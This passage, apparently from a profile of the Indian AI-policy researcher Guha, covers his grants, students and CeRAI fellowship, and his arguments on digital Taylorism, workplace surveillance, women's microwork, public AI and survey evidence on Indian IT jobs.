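The three grants total 3.2 million rupees, or roughly $40,000 at the exchange rates of the time, less than half of what he and Maynord won from Qualcomm as students. These are small sums, even though research costs less in India and a policy study needs little hardware. Two of the grants came from within IIT Bombay.

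### Students

In May 2024 Guha was advising five doctoral students and two master's students, and had two research associates or fellows. He also listed eight former students. Seven had taken the master's in public policy, one of them with a second adviser, and the eighth had taken an MPhil, a shorter research degree, in humanities and social science. Two of the eight had stayed on, one as a research associate and the other as a doctoral student.

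The first doctoral student started in 2020 and two more in 2021. The other two moved from the master's programme, which suggests that the programme was already supplying the Centre with researchers a few years after opening.

Abhishek Mali, one of Guha's doctoral students, describes his thesis as an investigation of "Digital Taylorism and AI" and their effect on the Indian worker. Digital Taylorism is the use of software to measure, divide and direct work in detail. It is named after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements in the name of "scientific management", and is one of the three research topics at the top of Guha's page. Like Guha, Mali has a technical background, with a first degree in mechanical engineering and a master's in modelling and simulation. He also writes opinion articles for Marathi newspapers.

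### Present post

In July 2026 the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras still listed Guha as an assistant professor at the Centre in Bombay, working on AI, AI policy, and AI and labour. He has been a fellow at CeRAI since at least November 2025, when its *Affiliates* page listed him as one of six Associate Faculty Fellows. The others included a computer scientist, a lawyer and a professor of finance. CeRAI lists its affiliates separately from its own faculty and researchers, so the fellowship is most likely a link between institutions rather than a second job.

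Guha had already dealt with the work of at least two of the other affiliates. Tarunima Prabhakar, the discussant at his 2019 talk, and Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, are both Associate Research Fellows.

CeRAI is also interested in AI and employment. In October 2026 it published a white paper, which mainly argues that AI in India more often takes over some of the tasks in a job than the whole job, according to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs calls for India-specific labour* (2026). The researchers drew on evidence from call centres and other outsourced office work, manufacturing, sanitation, law and software. As an affiliate, Guha may not have worked on the paper, so it is better evidence of why CeRAI would want him as a fellow than of what he does there. There is no sign that either post has changed since July.

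## Research and public arguments on AI and work

In his research and talks on AI and work, Guha mostly argues that AI's effects on workers depend on who owns it and who decides how to use it. He was making this argument by early 2018 and has since applied it to office monitoring, women's jobs and public funding. His papers are mainly conceptual, so most of the evidence for or against them comes from other people's research.

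### Power and ownership

In the abstract of his first NIPFP talk, in February 2018, Guha predicted that AI as it then existed would destroy a significant share of Indian jobs unless society and the economy changed radically. He expected the losses to affect everyone "from farmers to engineers". But he also thought that, with the right politics, AI could make India productive enough to emancipate its workers. He criticised people who dismissed AI for political reasons, arguing that this would leave society vulnerable to it. He also criticised "neoliberal technocrats" for ignoring the structural changes that prosperity would need.

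The technocrats' mistake is solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as if technology could solve them. Suppose a rural district's clinics have too few doctors. A company can sell the state a program that diagnoses patients, and officials can then argue about its accuracy without asking why there are so few doctors.

In the 2019 talk, Guha extended the complaint to AI's critics. He argued that most of them asked whether systems were biased or transparent but ignored who owned them. He thought this legitimised solutionism and blamed technology for problems with social causes. In the clinic example, a critic might correctly show that the program misdiagnoses women, and the company could fix it, but the district would still have too few doctors.

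Guha described two popular remedies for job losses as band-aids: universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. He probably thought so because neither changes who owns the machines. He wanted to rethink work, wages and property, including whether data should count as property, but the two abstracts contain few details of the alternative.

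Guha made similar arguments outside economics seminars, including in the 2018 interviews with Purkayastha. In one of his two lectures at the Bangalore winter school, on the "vacuity" of AI ethics, he explained why he finds ethics inadequate as a framework for governing AI. In the other, he connected the ethics debate to labour and economic rights. He has also discussed AI on podcasts in Hindi and Bangla.

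### Monitoring at work

Guha's argument is most concrete when he applies it to digital Taylorism, the detailed control of work through software. He presented a paper, "The Automated Workplace: Digital Taylorism in India", at an online discussion on 9 April hosted by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The Leaflet, an Indian legal news site, published an account of the event without giving the year, but Guha referred to India's data protection law as a bill, so the discussion took place before parliament passed it in August 2023. Digital Taylorism was still one of his research topics in May 2024, but the paper was not on his list of peer-reviewed publications, so it may have been a draft. It is unclear whether he did fieldwork for it.

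*The Invisible Algorithm*, by the Indian law students Tiwari and Khan, describes one example, the monitoring of employees at the IT services company Cognizant. Software tracks each employee's mouse and keyboard, checking for a mouse movement every five minutes and some typing every fifteen. Employees who fall short risk an automatic sign-out, a cut in billing and a manager's attention. The software cannot distinguish a programmer who spends twenty minutes reading a difficult piece of code from one who has left their desk.

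At the discussion, Guha traced the idea back to the factory. He said workers organised much of their own work before Taylor, after which professional managers took over and measured everything. Workers accepted this, he said, because measurement gave them a basis for demanding pay. That account is too simple, since workers at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal went on strike over stopwatch timing in 1911. Digital monitoring became common in the 2000s, especially in India's outsourced office work, where employers tried to record when staff left their cubicles. Machine learning then added facial recognition and other biometric checks. The last stage was software that supposedly detects which employees are irritable or likely to harass a colleague, which Guha called fraud because no AI can tell what a person feels.

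His main claim was that digital Taylorism has nothing to do with productivity or science. He called it "an arbitrary terror mechanism" that keeps employees jumpy. But when someone asked why companies see higher productivity, he answered that workers are under more strain and more afraid to speak out, which seems to conflict with his main claim. He could reply that the software makes people work harder without organising the work better, and this may well be true. An employer would still call the result productivity, so the harm to workers is a stronger objection than doubt about whether the method works.

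A newer reason to record workers is to train robots. Bhattacharya (2026), in *ProWorker Artificial Intelligence Reshaping the Direction of Technology*, describes a garment factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, where hundreds of people sewed with cameras on their heads that recorded every stitch and hand movement. Some worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and earned hardly anything extra for being filmed. Taylor's managers studied a skilled worker to instruct other workers, but these recordings are used to train machines that might take the workers' jobs.

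Guha told the Internet Freedom Foundation that India had an "absolute policy vacuum" on workplace surveillance and that only regulation could stop a practice that the market encourages. The government later replaced 29 labour laws with four codes on 21 November 2025, but Tiwari and Khan found no provision in any of the codes on employers' surveillance of workers' data. India now has a data law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but it does little for monitored workers because it lets employers process personal data for "employment purposes" without consent.

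Tiwari and Khan identify other gaps. The definition of a working day leaves out the time delivery workers spend logged in and waiting for orders, so platforms pay only for the deliveries. The rules on unfair labour practices require proof of intent, which is hard to find in a program whose bias comes from old data. They also argue that dismissal by software falls outside the rules on notice and compensation, because these were written for decisions made by a person. This argument is less convincing, since the rules cover termination by the employer, and a company that uses software to make the decision is still the employer.

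Guha's call for democratic oversight could mean many things in practice, but Tiwari and Khan give more specific examples from abroad. Ontario requires employers with 25 or more staff to publish a policy on how they monitor them. A 2024 European Union directive gives platform workers the right to an explanation of automated decisions and a review by a human who can reverse them. But a rule for offices would miss many Indian workers because, as Raju and Rawat point out in *From Bathroom Restrictions to "Algorithmic Cruelty"*, most of India's labour force is informal.

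### Women and platform work

Guha's two papers on gender, both written with Satyam Mohla and Bishnupriya Bagh of IIT Bombay, are about the people who prepare data for AI. In *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry* (2021), Mohla, Bagh and Guha argued that researchers had concentrated on biased programs and neglected the industry's effects on women's work. It is a position paper based on published studies, with no fieldwork or new data.

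They argue that machine learning needs huge amounts of labelled data, which is expensive for a company to produce itself. Companies therefore divide the work into tiny tasks and pay for each one through online platforms, an arrangement called microwork. The workers are scattered and easy to replace, so they have little bargaining power and their wages fall. The authors call this a distributed form of digital Taylorism. They argue that it harms women more, because women have less representation in unions and do more unpaid work at home, and because platforms don't provide the leave and health benefits of an ordinary job. As more work moves to platforms, more women may leave paid work.

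Most of this is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The paper cites a 2017 International Labour Organization survey of crowd workers, in which only one in three were women. That would show that platforms push women out only if women had held more than a third of the jobs that platform work replaced, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. In the same survey, 15% of women and 5% of men mentioned care work at home as a factor. The paper presents this as a sign that crowd work suits women badly, but it could equally mean that some women choose it because they can do it at home. The paper is also wrong to describe women's share of American computing degrees as having "sunk" to 37.1% by the early 1980s, when it was about the highest it has ever been.

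The later version is Mohla, Bagh and Guha (2024), in *Thinking beyond Bias*. Its conference-name line still has the template's placeholder text, so it may also be a draft. The authors reworded most of the text and added illustrations, but kept the same argument and statistics. Their estimate of job losses, for example, is still from a 2018 International Monetary Fund paper, which put 11% of women's jobs at risk from AI and other digital technologies, a higher share than for men. The IMF paper came out more than four years before ChatGPT, and a 2024 paper on women in clerical work needed newer evidence.

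Bias research gives people remedies they can use now, which is the best reply to the criticism of it. New York City bans automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and notify candidates at least ten days before using the tool. American regulators have also used a "four-fifths rule", which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the employer should have to explain the difference. Tiwari and Khan describe a case in which the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its software had automatically rejected applicants because of their age and sex. Settlements set no precedent, but rejected applicants can get them without a change of economic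 system.

Mohla and colleagues could accept all of this, since they asked researchers to look beyond bias, not to stop studying it. One of their own examples is a biased recruiting tool, which Amazon abandoned because it rejected women. But a program that monitors men and women equally closely, or reads everyone's emotions equally badly, could pass an audit, which fits their argument.

### Public language systems and public AI

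Mohla and Guha applied the critical approach to Guha's old field in a 2023 review, "Socio-economic landscape of digital transformation and public NLP systems". They sorted thirty language systems that affect the public into families such as finance, healthcare, law and security, and examined the assumptions behind them. In his doctoral work, Guha had measured how often a program correctly worked out what a phrase referred to. In the review, he and Mohla also asked who uses such programs and on whom.

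Guha's proposal for who should control AI is harder to determine. *AI*, a NewsClick opinion article from the ChatGPT period, credits him with the idea of treating AI as a "public good". It quotes one sentence from him, which calls for international cooperation, "large, public funded, and distributed AI research", and AI public works and education. The article does not include his original text, so it's unclear who he thought should run these programmes or how much they should cost.

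In economics, a public good is something, such as street lighting, that people can use without leaving less for others and can't easily be excluded from. AI fits this definition only partly. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and its owner can charge for access. Guha probably used the phrase more loosely, to mean something the public pays for and controls.

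*On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues that a government could fund a language model without owning chip factories or data centres. It also concedes that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, because of political constraints and a lack of competition. India's government has planned to spend 10,000 crore rupees (100 billion) on computing infrastructure and offer it as a service to startups. Moneycontrol's *GoI's Rs 10,000 crore plan for a 'sovereign AI' computing infrastructure* criticises this as a poor use of public funds. Guha would hardly count it as public ownership of AI if the resulting products belong to private companies.

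A more serious objection is that public ownership can strengthen state surveillance. In *Artificial Intelligence and its Discontents-II*, Govindu (2021) warned that AI increases the power of large corporations and the state's power to watch and control people. In *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, Vipra (2024) argued that digital sovereignty should not mean that the government is free to impose its wishes on its people. She wanted the state to put public welfare ahead of both large domestic companies and its own attachment to surveillance.

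Guha has a partial answer. At the Internet Freedom Foundation he said that nobody should use AI for policing, judicial work or policymaking. But under public ownership, the government that would have to obey this rule would also own the systems. Workers can at least ask the state to restrain a private employer, but restraining the state requires independent courts and a privacy law with few exemptions for the government, which public funding does not by itself provide.

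The phrase "public good" has also become less useful. After the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, BehanBox's *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (2026) described a meeting where everyone from technology companies to policymakers had talked about AI as a public good without offering evidence or specifics. A company can use the phrase and still keep its model, but it could not so easily adopt Guha's challenge to private ownership.

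### Evidence on Indian jobs

Guha's 2018 prediction of heavy job losses is hard to test because it had no figure or date. The usual reply is that AI changes the tasks within a job more often than it removes the job. Mohla and colleagues answered that tools that assist workers still reduce the number of jobs at the lower and middle levels. If a tool lets four people do the work of five, the company needs one person fewer unless it gets more work, even though no one's whole job has been automated. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether demand will grow fast enough to offset these losses.

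The most detailed evidence is from India's IT industry, where nearly five million software developers do a lot of the work that AI is good at. In *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed the industry for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in New Delhi. They questioned 651 people in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, 72% of them in person. In their summary, they describe these as 651 firms, but some large firms had more than one respondent. Most questions were about the direction of change rather than its size.

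They found no sign of mass job losses. Hiring had slowed, however, and beginners were the most affected:

| Question | Decrease | No major change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring since the firm adopted AI | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Entry-level jobs, past 24 months | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Mid-level jobs | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior jobs | 14% | 82% | 4% |

Mishra and colleagues concluded that AI mainly complements skilled technical workers. Across 14 occupations, those more exposed to AI tended to have growing demand, and exposure accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.51). Demand rose for software developers and statisticians but fell for human resources and legal staff. However, the demand scale had two levels of increase and only one of decrease, so a firm that cut a few posts counted the same as one that cut most of them.

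Another result is harder to reconcile with the authors' conclusion. Of the 1,928 business divisions that respondents identified as most affected by AI, 38% had smaller teams and higher output. The authors treat this as evidence that AI is "labour-augmenting" rather than labour-displacing. It does show higher productivity, but displacement would also leave smaller teams producing more. Total employment could still grow if other teams expanded, and the authors say it has. However, one of the official comparisons they cite ends in 2023–24, well before the survey.

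OpenAI supported the study, and the idea came out of discussions with two of its staff in January 2025. ICRIER says it accepts no corporate funding with a mandate that conflicts with its research agenda, and the authors published the 65% figure, which is not good publicity for an AI company. OpenAI's interest in the findings is a better reason to be careful with the optimistic interpretation than to reject the numbers. The authors say their conclusions may need revisiting if the use of generative AI expands dramatically.

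CeRAI's October 2026 white paper covers more kinds of work and supports the argument about tasks. Guha is a fellow at CeRAI, but there is no sign that he wrote any of the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026), the researchers also argue that studying whole professions can hide how AI affects different groups of workers, which is close to Guha's own concern. For example, an average for "software developers" would combine the senior staff in ICRIER's survey, whose jobs were stable, with graduates who couldn't get a first job.

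Outside IT, the risk so far looks different from the one Guha described in 2018. Malik and Jain (2026), in *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, expect limited displacement for now in the low-productivity sectors that employ the most people, and worry more that these workers will miss out on the gains from AI. The outlook is worse for educated young people. *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026), from ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, points out that they already face a shortage of middle-skill work and that many new jobs are in farming or informal services.
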